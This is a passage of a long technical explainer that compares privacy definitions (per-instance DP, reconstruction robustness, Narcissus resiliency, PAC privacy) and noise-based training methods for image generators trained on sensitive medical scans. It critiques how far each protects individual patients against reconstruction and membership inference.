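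A per-instance ε is calculated from everybody's data, so disclosing one person's value can reveal information about others. Suppose a hospital tells each patient their own value, and Bob, who has a rare malformation, receives a very low one. He can infer that somebody else in the collection has the same malformation. If he knows that his brother is the only other person with it, he learns that his brother was a patient there. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* treats the value as a confidential certificate that the data holder should not share even with the people in the dataset, and Wei and colleagues also expect hospitals and other data holders to keep their results secret.

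*Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) offers a partial solution, which is to add separate noise to the per-instance privacy values before releasing them. The method applies to a type of training that adds random noise to the loss function, and its most accurate results are for generalized linear models, which are far simpler than image generators.

Keeping the per-instance values secret is not enough if the hospital acts on them. Thudi and colleagues distinguish two procedures. If the hospital trains with DP-SGD, calculates the values for its own information and releases the same model regardless, the original guarantee still holds. If it removes the most exposed patients and retrains, as Wei and colleagues propose, who stays in the training set depends on everyone else's records, and the original accounting does not cover that choice. Releasing a model only if every patient's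 value is below some limit causes the same problem, because the release itself reveals something about the data. Similarly, if the hospital adds only as much noise as its actual patients need, the amount of noise depends on their records.

### Do sensitive images meet the assumptions?

Independence is the easiest assumption to check, and medical collections usually violate it because they include repeat scans and relatives. If 10,000 scans come from 250 patients with 40 nearly identical scans each, the collection protects Alice about as well as 250 records would. For a record 3σ from the average, the distance between the bell curves is 0.19 instead of 0.03. The hospital can correct for this by counting patients or families instead of scans, as with DP.

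The assumption that there are no outliers is harder to defend. Bassily and colleagues' theorem for sums requires every possible value to be reasonably common, and no collection of scans has that property. The theorems describe a real effect for patients with common findings, since thousands of similar chests make it hard to tell whether one was in the training set. But they offer little protection to a patient with a one-in-90,000 feature. Excluding outliers in advance is hard for the same reason that checking regularity is, because the hospital's own scans contain too little information about what is rare in the population.

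The third assumption is that attackers have limited prior information, which the hospital does not control. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) argues that this is the right model for many practical applications, and it seems fair for a curious stranger. But a radiographer may have access to the whole archive. Public data can also give an attacker prior information. If a hospital trains on 100,000 X-rays and 99,000 come from a public collection, only the other 1,000 records can hide its own patients.

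The attacker may also learn more after the hospital releases its model. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about the attacker's knowledge "very brittle" because later releases can invalidate them. A guarantee that depends on the other patients' records weakens if those records leak years later, whereas a DP guarantee does not.

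## What must a guarantee against reconstruction assume?

A reconstruction attack indicates a leak only if it succeeds more often than the best guess made without the model, a baseline called the *prior success rate*. Someone who has never seen the hospital's generator could draw an ordinary healthy chest and quite possibly match a patient, because a typical picture is usually close to at least one of 100,000 X-rays. The prior success rate depends on what counts as a match and on what the attacker already knows about the patients. Anyone who promises protection against reconstruction has to specify both, or prove a limit that holds whatever they are.

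### Comparing an attack with a blind guess

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes built this comparison into a definition, *reconstruction robustness*, in 2022. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, state it as follows. (This is a different Cohen from the one who wrote on copyright.) The hospital draws a training set S at random from a distribution and trains a model on it. The attacker sees the model and hands in a guess z, and a rule chosen in advance decides whether z counts as a reconstruction of something in S. The training program is robust if, for every attacker,

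Pr[z reconstructs something in S] ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

where κ is the prior success rate, the highest probability that any fixed guess would match a random training set.

Differential privacy (DP) gives this protection to each patient's record. Suppose an attacker knows every other patient's scan and, given them, has a 1 per cent chance of guessing Alice's closely enough. If the hospital trains without Alice's scan, the model can't improve that chance. DP limits how much including her scan can raise the probability of any outcome, including a successful guess, so the attacker's chance is then at most e^ε · 1% + δ, however "close enough" is defined.

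Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a tighter limit. If δ = 0 and the prior success rate is p, the attacker's success rate is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

In other words, the odds of success rise by a factor of at most e^ε.

| Chance of success without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 10 |
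|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000003% | 0.0003% | 0.002% |

The first row is membership inference with even odds. At ε = 8 the guarantee gives almost no protection against that attack, but an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a whole scan still nearly always fails. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) points to evidence that developers who only want to stop reconstruction can add less noise and get a better model.

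Whether ε = 8 prevents reconstruction therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who has Alice's X-ray from another clinic, or who has narrowed the possibilities to 100 candidate images, is in the second row of the table, not the third. The tighter limit also holds only if the patients' records are independent, because it concerns everything an attacker can learn about Alice, not just the effect of her record. If the collection contains forty of her scans and treats each as a separate record, the table does not apply to her. Swanberg and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record for another, and the ε for a swap can be twice that for a removal. When δ is above zero, their limit on an attack against n people has an extra term of roughly nδ.

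### The Mona Lisa

Reconstruction robustness can fail to rule out the recovery of private images when another image is easy to guess, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. Suppose each image in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. Unless the dataset is very small, it almost certainly contains the Mona Lisa, so a blind guess of that painting almost always succeeds and κ is close to 1. The inequality's upper bound on an attack's success probability is then about 1 or more, so no attack can exceed it, even one that recovers a private citizen's photograph every time. The same could happen in a hospital whose archive always includes a standard calibration image.

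One possible repair is to count a reconstruction only if its probability of matching a fresh dataset is below some threshold. Cohen and colleagues show that no single threshold works. If the Mona Lisa appears in half of all datasets, the threshold has to be at most one half to exclude it. But if the data are random bits and the attacker tries to guess one of them, every guess matches a fresh dataset half the time. With that threshold, no guess would count, and a program that published all the bits would pass the test.

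Their solution, *Narcissus resiliency*, uses each attacker as its own baseline. The hospital draws a second dataset T from the same distribution and never uses it for training. The attacker sees the model trained on S and hands in one guess, z. For every attacker and every distribution in a stated family, the definition requires

Pr[z reconstructs something in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z reconstructs something in T] + δ

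An attacker who submits the Mona Lisa succeeds equally often on both sides, so this attack does not violate the guarantee. An attacker who can extract an ordinary person's photograph 90 per cent of the time almost never matches T, so the program fails the guarantee unless δ is about 0.9.

The strength of Narcissus resiliency depends on what counts as a reconstruction. If the attacker submits a yes-or-no test and succeeds when the test accepts a randomly chosen record, Narcissus resiliency with ε = 0 is equivalent to security against membership inference. Another choice of rule and distributions gives differential privacy. Weaker choices allow programs that add no noise, such as a deterministic one from Cohen and colleagues that estimates a count from independent records.

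DP also implies a version of the Narcissus inequality for each patient when the records are independent. The probability that an attacker matches Alice's scan is at most e^ε times what it would be if the hospital had replaced her scan with a fresh draw, plus δ. After that replacement, the attacker is trying to match a scan that the hospital never used.

All of this requires a distribution, but an outsider who attacks a published model has only that one model. Under the definition that researchers applied to Stable Diffusion, an image is extractable if some efficient procedure can produce it from the model. Cohen and colleagues point out that every image meets this definition if it is read literally, because a program can always ignore the model and print the image. They propose instead that an image counts as extracted if a program that produces it using the model is much shorter than the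 shortest program that could produce a match without the model. If nobody could store a scan in less than 50 kilobytes, a 2-kilobyte script that retrieves it from the weights would score 1 − 2/50 = 0.96, where values near 1 indicate strong evidence of extraction. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so an investigator can only try several compression methods and see how small the image gets.

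### When the attacker does not know the distribution

The definitions so far assume that the attacker knows the data distribution. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* that this assumption can make ordinary statistics look more dangerous than they are, and that protection against reconstruction should account for what the attacker does not know.

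Suppose each patient's record is 100 random bits, and a hospital groups them into 50 pairs and publishes, for each patient, whether the bits in each pair agree. An attacker who already has Alice's record can check whether its 50 answers appear in the release. If the release has 100,000 rows, an outsider's answers have only about a 1 in 11 billion chance of matching one of them, so membership inference works almost perfectly. But the release prevents reconstruction of anybody's record, because an attacker without the record can't guess any of its bits better than by flipping a coin.

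Kaplan and colleagues extend Narcissus resiliency by first drawing a distribution at random from a wider family, then drawing both S and T from that distribution. The attacker knows only the family. A program that satisfies the inequality under these conditions is *Bayesian extraction-safe*.

In the main example, each record is a list of yes-or-no features, and each feature's frequency in the population is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The hospital publishes the exact average of the records. Kaplan and colleagues prove that, with enough features, publishing this average is safe against an attacker who tries to recover some patient's record with at most 4 per cent of its entries wrong. The average shows how many patients have each feature but not which ones, so the attacker has to guess who has each feature that is neither very rare nor very common.

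This protection comes from the randomness of the other patients' data, as in noiseless privacy, and it likewise fails against an attacker who knows all the other records. Kaplan and colleagues therefore add a condition about side information, which is anything the attacker might already know about the dataset or the distribution. An attack counts only if the recovered record was still sufficiently surprising given that information. They measure surprise by −log(probability), so a record the attacker already thought likely scores low.

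Under this condition, adding noise to the average is enough, and the noise only has to give DP for each feature separately. If 1,024 features each had ε = 0.1, the ε for a whole record could be as high as 102, too high to give meaningful protection against membership inference. Kaplan and colleagues prove that protecting against reconstruction does not require the dataset to grow in proportion to any power of the number of features, whereas protecting against membership inference does.

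An extraction-safe release can still let an attacker learn individual facts about a patient, so extraction safety is not intended as a privacy definition. If a release revealed that Alice has HIV and nothing else about her, it could still be extraction-safe, because nobody would have reconstructed her record.

### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows the data distribution and the training program, sees the output, and tries to achieve some goal, such as recovering an image to within a stated error. The program is PAC-private for that goal if no attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, can succeed more often than a stated rate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

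Their main theorem uses *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the data. It is zero if the output has nothing to do with the data. If p is the prior success rate and q is the success rate after seeing the output, then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ mutual information

The left-hand side measures how far q differs from p. When p is 1 per cent, it reaches 0.1 when q is about 8 per cent and 1 when q is about 36 per cent. A hospital that keeps the mutual information below a budget of 0.1 therefore limits the attacker's success rate to about 8 per cent. The table gives the limits for other priors.

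| Chance of success without the model | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 6% | 52% |

The bottom rows are very different from those for DP. With ε = 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct guess rises to at most three in a billion, but a PAC budget of 1 allows it to reach 6 per cent, because mutual information is an average. Suppose Alice's scan is equally likely to be any of a billion images, and a program publishes it in full with probability 4.8 per cent and otherwise publishes nothing. The mutual information is 0.048 · ln(1,000,000,000), or about 1.

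The theorem covers every goal at once, so the hospital doesn't have to choose a similarity measure or threshold to calculate the budget. Xiao and Devadas say that distance between images may not capture everything sensitive in them, and suggest instead measuring how hard it is to identify a record or tell whether it was in the training data.

The budget also covers the whole dataset, so each patient's share is usually smaller. Xiao and Devadas consider a budget of 1 and records that are each equally likely to take any of 100 values. In general, the chance of identifying a given record is at most 36 per cent, but if the records are independent and the program treats them all alike, the limit falls to 17 per cent for 10 records and 6 per cent for 50.

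DP also limits mutual information. For n records and δ = 0, mutual information is at most 0.5 · ε² · n² for any data distribution. With 100,000 records and ε = 1, this bound is five billion, which is far too large to be useful as a PAC budget, even though DP at ε = 1 protects each record well. A small PAC budget does not generally imply DP either.

PAC privacy is attractive in practice because the hospital can set the noise by simulation. It runs the program on many random datasets, measures how much the output varies in each direction, and adds noise to match. It doesn't have to prove how much one record could affect the output in the worst case, whereas DP-SGD has to limit that effect by clipping every gradient.

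Xiao and Devadas added noise to the average of a random half of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. To keep the mutual information below 1, they needed noise with an average length of 0.28, whereas the worst-case calculation required 17.7, about 63 times as much. They knew the data distribution exactly because they had chosen the half at random themselves. A hospital could do the same with its own pool of images. It would not have to guess what the attacker knows about the pool, since the limit on mutual information holds even if the attacker has every image in it and only the selection is secret.

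### A PAC-private image generator

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to image generators. Adding noise to millions of weights would ruin a generator, so Miao and colleagues leave a public diffusion model unchanged and train only a small *adapter*. In some experiments the adapter is a set of extra weights in selected layers, and in others it is a list of 768 numbers that serves as a new word in the model's vocabulary.

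Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new training set from the private images, of the same size and with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and about 37 per cent are missing.
2. Train the adapter on it from the same starting point. Repeat both steps until the total variation among the adapters settles, which took 96 runs.
3. Calculate the covariance of the adapters, which describes how much they vary and in which directions.
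4. Train one final adapter on the private images, add random noise once, and release it or the pictures made with it.

If λᵢ is the variance in direction i and β is the budget, the noise in that direction has variance

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / 2β

Suppose the adapters have variances of 100 and 1 in two directions, and β = 0.5. The noise then has variances of 110 and 11, or standard deviations of about 10.5 and 3.3. Directions in which the adapters hardly vary get little noise, which preserves whatever the adapters agree on. DP-SGD, by contrast, adds equal noise in every direction at every step.

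Miao and colleagues compared the two methods by training classifiers on the synthetic images and testing them on real ones. The table gives the accuracy, with DP-SGD before the slash and the PAC method after it.

| Images | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 35.7 / 36.4 | 37.2 / 43.1 | 39.9 / 52.6 |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 33.1 / 33.4 | 35.5 / 39.6 | 37.6 / 46.4 |
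| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 12.3 / 12.7 | 14.1 / 26.4 | 14.8 / 30.2 |

The PAC method did better throughout, though at ε = 3 the differences are well within the margin of error. Neither method is accurate enough for medical use. There are eight types of blood cell, so guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and even at ε = 50 the PAC method reached only 30.2 per cent. The comparison also handicaps DP-SGD, because Miao and colleagues used batches of only eight images for both methods, far too few for the gradients to outweigh DP-SGD's noise.

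The ε values for the PAC method come from a conversion that is generous to the method. Miao and colleagues choose the PAC budget that gives the same limit as DP for an attacker with a specific prior success rate. At ε = 10, that rate is about 1 in 22,000 and the matching budget is about 10. By their calculation, both guarantees let this attacker succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. For an attacker whose prior success rate is one in a billion, DP with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits success to about 0.003 per cent, while a PAC budget of 10 allows 52 per cent. If 10,000 independent patients share the budget equally, the PAC limit for each is about 0.01 per cent, but the guarantee does not ensure an equal split.

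The theorem and the procedure also use different covariances. The theorem requires the true covariance, meaning how much the adapter would vary across training sets drawn from the population. The procedure estimates it by resampling the hospital's one private dataset. Xiao and Devadas prove that simulation can work with high confidence, but their proof requires fresh datasets from the distribution, a limit on the size of the output, and more simulations as the output gets longer. Miao and colleagues stop resampling when the total variation changes by less than 5 per cent, which does not meet those conditions.

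The variance estimate can be badly wrong. The differences among 96 adapters span at most 95 directions, but the adapter that serves as a new word has 768 dimensions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 673 directions, and the formula adds no noise there. If the final adapter differs from the earlier ones in any of those directions, the published procedure releases that part of the adapter unchanged. The amount of noise also depends on the private images, which raises the same difficulty as setting noise from per-instance privacy values.

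The experiments with faces show how much the choice of population matters. For each of 50 celebrities, Miao and colleagues trained an adapter on 12 photographs and measured how closely the generated faces resembled that person. At ε = 10 the similarity was 0.103 for the PAC method and 0.002 for DP-SGD. They count the higher figure as a success, which makes sense if the goal is to generate pictures of a particular person. All the resampled training sets show the same person, so the face varies little between adapters and the noise largely preserves it. The calculation assumes the attacker already knows what the person looks like, and protects only the particular photographs. If a hospital used this method on a few scans of Alice, it would protect the individual scans but reveal her anatomy.

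### What an average can hide

Mutual information can be small even when a program exposes someone completely. Suppose one in 1,000 of the training sets a hospital might have drawn includes a patient with Alice's implant. A program always returns a fixed generator built from public X-rays. If it finds such a patient, it also publishes a description detailed enough to pick that patient out of the world's eight billion people.

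The mutual information of this leak has two parts. Whether the program publishes a description contributes about 0.008. The description itself contributes at most ln(8,000,000,000), or 22.8, but the program publishes it only one time in 1,000, so it adds at most 0.023. The total is at most about 0.03, well within a budget of 0.1, even though the program always exposes Alice if she is in the training set.

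The PAC guarantee still holds, because before anyone knows which training set the hospital has, an attacker has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning anything from the program, but that does not help Alice. Kaplan and colleagues make the same objection to mutual information as a measure of what an attacker knows beforehand, since a low average can still allow one outcome that reveals a great deal. Reconstruction robustness and Narcissus resiliency do not solve the problem either, because they also average over random training sets, and this program could satisfy either of them with δ = 0.001.

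DP rules out both this program and the generator that drew Alice's implant. A hospital could make the other definitions stricter by requiring the limit to hold separately for each patient who might be in the data. But the hospital would then need to know which rare patients exist, or cover every possible one, as DP does.

### How realistic is the worst-case attacker?

Defenders of weaker guarantees reply that stronger ones protect hospitals against unrealistic attackers. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues point out that the attacker in the standard DP analysis can interfere with the dataset and the training process, and already has the image but wants to know whether it was in the training set. Hospitals guard their data closely, and anyone with access to it would have little reason to attack a model. Ziller and colleagues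 also argue that patients probably worry more about somebody recovering their scans than about membership inference.

One study trained classifiers with DP-SGD on RadImageNet, a large set of radiology images, and HAM10000, a smaller set of skin lesion images. For each ε, it calculated the highest possible reconstruction risk under two sets of assumptions, then ran an actual attack. The worst-case attacker already has the target image. The relaxed attacker does not, but has a method that can recover it perfectly. The attacker the study calls realistic knows the model and controls its design and training settings, but has no access to the data. The accuracy score is 100 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing.

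| Collection | ε | Accuracy score | Worst-case risk | Relaxed risk | Attack actually tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 8 | 68.8 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Radiology | 32 | 70.0 | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Radiology | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Radiology | no DP | 71.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 37.5 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 20 | 42.8 | 22% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
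| Skin lesions | no DP | 51.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tiny amount of noise stopped the attack without measurably reducing accuracy on the skin lesions, and Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent. But insisting on a small ε can make medical models much less accurate. When they trained a model to outline liver tumours, its overlap with the doctors' outlines was 28 per cent without DP, 6 per cent at ε = 20 and 1 per cent at ε = 1.

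This is a good argument for adding some noise in every case, but it doesn't justify promising privacy at ε = 10⁹. The zeros in the last column are for one attack, and Swanberg and colleagues warn that a better one could overturn such results. Ziller and colleagues counted an image as reconstructed only if its structural similarity to the original was above 80 per cent, so a blurrier image that still showed Alice's implant would count as a failed reconstruction. They tested classifiers and a model that outlines organs, but no image generators. They also regard membership inference as a minor concern, which would not reassure the patients of an HIV clinic, and a radiographer with access to the archive is a plausible attacker.

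The argument is stronger at moderate values of ε, where a calculated limit supports it. On the skin lesions at ε = 20, the relaxed attacker succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time however good the reconstruction method is, and the accuracy score is 9 points lower than without DP. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off if it told its patients that the 1 per cent limit assumes an attacker who does not already have their images.

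## Can training on noisy images replace a formal guarantee?

Ziller and colleagues found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the gradients stopped a reconstruction attack on medical classifiers. Other researchers add the noise to the training images instead. A generator trained without clean scans seems to have nothing to copy, and its image quality drops less than with DP-SGD. The evidence for these methods is lower copying scores and a theory about the data distribution.

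### Learning from damaged images

*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method meant to let a model learn, for example, what X-rays look like in general without memorizing specific patients' scans. Before training, the method permanently deletes a random share of the pixels in every image, up to 90 per cent.

Training on the remaining pixels alone would fail because the network would not be penalized for bad guesses about the missing ones. So at each step the program hides a few more pixels from the network, then scores it on all the pixels that survived the first deletion, including those just hidden. The network can't tell which gaps are new, so it has to fill them all well. Daras and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best network under this objective predicts the average of all the clean images that fit the visible pixels. The proof requires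 that every hidden pixel had some chance of surviving the first deletion.

A public model fine-tuned on 3,000 celebrity faces in the ordinary way often produced near-identical copies of them. When it was trained on the same faces with noise added and 80 per cent of the pixels removed, it produced new faces of somewhat lower quality. In *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) compared this method with others and also found less copying, but the FID (lower is better) rose from 8.81 to 11.7. Adding mild noise alone to the training images made the generated pictures worse and didn't solve the copying problem.

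Deleting pixels leaves the others unchanged, so a program that deletes 80 per cent of the 65,536 pixels in Alice's 256 × 256 greyscale X-ray still trains on about 13,000 exact values. Someone with a copy of the scan could easily recognize it from those values. The theorem describes what the network learns about the distribution, but it doesn't limit what the network's weights reveal about the values themselves.

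### Noisy images for the outline, clean ones for the detail

Shah and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use clean images for part of the training. They reason that the high-noise steps of generation settle the overall structure of a picture and the low-noise steps fill in the detail. A model that copies only detail could still produce new pictures. Their method starts from a chosen noise level σₙ:

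1. Make one noisy copy of each training image at level σₙ, and keep the same copy throughout training.
2. For noise levels above σₙ, add further noise to the noisy copies and train the network to recover the noisy copies. A correction in the formula turns this into a prediction of the clean image.
3. For noise levels below σₙ, train on the clean images as usual.

The single noisy copy matters because fresh noise averages out. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of one image. An ideal ordinary model, stopped at noise level σₙ, returns that image with different noise each time, so anyone can recover the image by averaging enough outputs. An ideal model trained with the new method returns the same noisy copy every time, so averaging removes none of the noise.

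The table gives their results on photographs of faces. A picture counts as a copy if its similarity to a training image exceeds 0.9, the threshold they chose for exact copies in this collection.

| Training images | Copies, ordinary training | Copies, new method | FID, ordinary training | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47.86% | 29.86% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| 1,000 | 33.92% | 7.52% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
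| 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |

With 1,000 training faces, the method removed more than three quarters of the copies and slightly improved the pictures. With 300, about three pictures in ten were still copies. With 3,000, ordinary training already produced few copies, so there was almost nothing left to gain by this measure. A looser threshold of 0.85, which Shah and colleagues use for possible memorization, flagged 21.6 per cent of the pictures after ordinary training on 3,000 faces and 20.1 per cent with the method.

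Training on noisy images alone reduced copying further, to 10.6 per cent with 300 faces, but the FID rose to 27.9. Values of σₙ between 0.4 and 4, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, gave useful compromises. Outside that range, the results became more like those of ordinary training.

The method did little to reduce copying in models guided by text. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, and the average similarity between a generated picture and its nearest training image fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. They explain that a caption can trigger a memorized picture whatever the starting noise. Adding their method to a technique aimed at captions lowered the similarity from 0.208 to 0.192. A hospital that guides its generator with radiology reports would probably need both.

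Shah and colleagues state that their method "does not come with any privacy guarantees". They do offer a theoretical reason to expect less copying.

### Why a good model fits the rare cases

The theory adapts an argument that Vitaly Feldman made about classifiers in 2020. Suppose the population contains a few common kinds of X-ray and a great many rare ones, a pattern called a *long tail*. In a collection of 100,000 X-rays, many kinds will appear exactly once. Some of those are so rare that the model will hardly ever encounter them again, so fitting them is pointless. Others each make up about one in 100,000 of the population, and fitting the single example improves the model's results on every future X-ray of that kind. The training program can't distinguish the two groups, so the best strategy is to fit them all.

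Shah and colleagues prove a version for diffusion models at a fixed noise level. The average error on new images is at least

(error on images that are not in the training set) + τ₁ · (total error on training images that are the only ones of their kind)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training images, α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is an average over kinds. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If half the kinds have a frequency of one in 100,000 and the other half one in ten million, τ₁ is about one in 100,000. If 20,000 X-rays are each the only one of its kind, and the model's error on each is one unit too high, its average error on new X-rays rises by about 0.2. If the more common kinds instead have a frequency of one in 5,000, an X-ray that appears once almost certainly belongs to a very rare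 kind, so τ₁ falls to about one in ten million and ignoring such X-rays barely raises the average error.

Noise makes different kinds of image harder to tell apart. With enough noise, rare kinds merge to form more common ones, the long tail disappears, and a model can do well without fitting any single image. Shah and colleagues conclude that a good model needs to memorize only at low noise levels, where their method uses the clean images.

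Their formal proof that noise merges groups covers only pairs of bell-curve groups that already overlap almost completely before any noise is added. Even the best possible test could tell such a pair apart only 50.08 per cent of the time. They expect similar results for other distributions, but the patients most at risk belong to groups that hardly overlap with any other.

The argument also concerns a model's average error over a population. It explains why a model can avoid fitting single images at high noise without losing quality, but it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about Alice. At low noise, it implies that a model that learns well from a long-tailed collection will fit her X-ray closely. DP limits this dependence on one record, which is probably part of why it reduces performance so much on collections with many small categories, such as CIFAR-100.

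### How much privacy does the noise provide?

Adding noise to an image can provide a differential privacy (DP) guarantee, which also covers anything computed from the noisy copy alone. In Shah and colleagues' method, the guarantee would extend to the training steps at noise levels above σₙ, because those steps never use a clean image.

The protection depends on the largest possible distance between two images, relative to the noise. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values between −1 and 1. An all-black image and an all-white one differ by 2 in every value, so they are 2 × √12,288, or about 222, apart. With noise of standard deviation 4, the top of the useful range, the bell curves of noise around the two images are 222/4, or about 55, standard deviations apart. This number is μ, the parameter of *Gaussian differential privacy*, a version of DP that measures protection by the distance between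 the curves. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 55 corresponds to an ε of more than 1,700, which gives no meaningful protection.

Black and white rectangles are an extreme pair, so the table includes milder ones. It gives the pixel difference for each pair on the 0-to-1 scale used in the extraction study of Stable Diffusion. The attacker knows both images, sees one noisy copy, and must identify which image it came from. A common maximum noise level in diffusion training is 80, which turns a picture into almost pure static.

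| Pixel difference between the two images | μ at noise 4 | Attacker right | μ at noise 80 | Attacker right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black and white) | 55 | always | 2.8 | 92% |
| 0.3 (clearly different photographs) | 17 | always | 0.8 | 66% |
| 0.1 (similar pictures) | 5.5 | 99.7% | 0.3 | 56% |

Noise of 4 hides almost nothing from this attacker, even when the pictures are similar. If two scans were identical except for a 5 × 5 pixel implant, with each of its 75 colour values differing by 1, the attacker would still be right about 86 per cent of the time. Matching the single-step guarantee of ε = 8, where the curves were about 1.67 standard deviations apart, would take noise of about 133.

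Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, reach a similar result without assuming a worst case. They calculated that, with noise of 2.25 or less, the ideal denoiser for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs puts at least 95 per cent of its weight on the photograph the noise was added to, in at least 95 per cent of cases. To guarantee that this weight usually stays below 60 per cent, the noise had to be about 22.5.

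Keeping one fixed noisy copy does help with privacy, because it prevents averaging out the noise. If a program made 100 copies of Alice's X-ray, each with fresh noise at level 4, the distance between the curves would grow by a factor of √100, and she would be as exposed as with a single copy at noise 0.4. Ordinary diffusion training makes a fresh copy every time it uses an image.

Shah and colleagues' method does not guarantee a finite ε at any setting of σₙ, because the steps below σₙ use the clean images directly, without clipping the gradients or adding noise to them. A hospital could train the low-noise part on public images instead, as DP-Wavelet does for fine detail, but a guarantee would then require far more noise in the high-noise part than Shah and colleagues found useful.

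### Why the diffusion noise itself does not count

DP-Promise counts the noise that diffusion training already adds to every image towards a differential privacy (DP) guarantee. At high noise levels, it treats the noisy image as a private release and adds no further noise to the gradients, which avoids a large loss of picture quality.

Gong and colleagues, who left DP-Promise out of their benchmark, explain the error. Diffusion training blends each image x with noise z to make x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, and the analysis of DP-Promise shows that x′ reveals little about x when a is small. But the program also uses z, as the target for the network's prediction, and anyone who has both x′ and z can recover the image:

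x = (x′ − √(1 − a) · z) / √a

If a = 0.01, a pixel of value 0.6 with noise z = 1.2 becomes 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 1.2, or about 1.254, which looks like almost pure noise. Anyone who knows z can subtract 0.995 × 1.2 to get 0.06, then divide by 0.1 to recover 0.6.

Noise protects a record only if the attacker doesn't know the noise. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient at the end and uses it for nothing else, but in DP-Promise the gradient depends on the noise through both the noisy image and the target. Gong and colleagues' argument invalidates DP-Promise's privacy proof, though it doesn't measure how much an attacker could recover in practice from gradients averaged over many images. Shah and colleagues' high-noise steps avoid this mistake because their target is the noisy copy, so the program never needs the noise that separates that copy from the clean image.

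### Why diffusion models often don't copy

Perhaps a hospital could do without added noise if it could predict when its generator would start to copy, and stop training before then. Theorists have made a lot of progress on this question since 2025. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists reasons why real models don't simply reproduce their training sets, including the low-dimensional structure of the data, the design of the network, the randomness of the training target and the length of training.

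The clearest evidence concerns the length of training. In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, models trained on larger collections began copying later. Each image usually comes up less often in a larger collection, but the delay also appeared when every step used the whole collection, so that the model processed each image equally often regardless of collection size. They attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser. It has a smooth part, close to the ideal denoiser for the whole population, which networks learn early, and a jagged part specific to the training images, which they learn late. Once a collection is large enough for a given network, the network can't represent the jagged part, and copying never starts.

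Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, write that this result has "largely resolved" the question of why large models don't memorize. They recommend that researchers study what a model learns before memorization begins. Their answer applies to large-scale training, so it doesn't cover a hospital with a few hundred scans.

Stopping training before the first copies appear doesn't prevent every leak. Bonnaire and colleagues found that a model's error on its training images fell below its error on held-out images some time before the first copies appeared, so membership inference could succeed on a model that has never produced a copy. Marion and Wu also found that common quality scores don't reveal when copying starts. They trained networks on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured the FID of the generated pictures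 against both training and held-out images. The two scores stayed almost equal even while a model went from producing new pictures to producing copies.

Dodson and colleagues found the noise levels at which a model copies its training images. They trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 92.2 per cent of the pictures it generated were copies. A second model, trained on all 50,000 images, produced none. Replacing the first model with the second only at noise levels between 0.14 and 8.4 reduced copying to zero, and the reverse replacement raised it to 92.2 per cent. Swapping the models at higher or lower levels made almost no difference. This supports treating noise levels differently, and the critical range includes the settings that worked for Shah and colleagues. However, each figure comes from only 256 pictures, so a result of zero is compatible with a copying rate of up to about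 1.2 per cent.

### What the theories assume about the data

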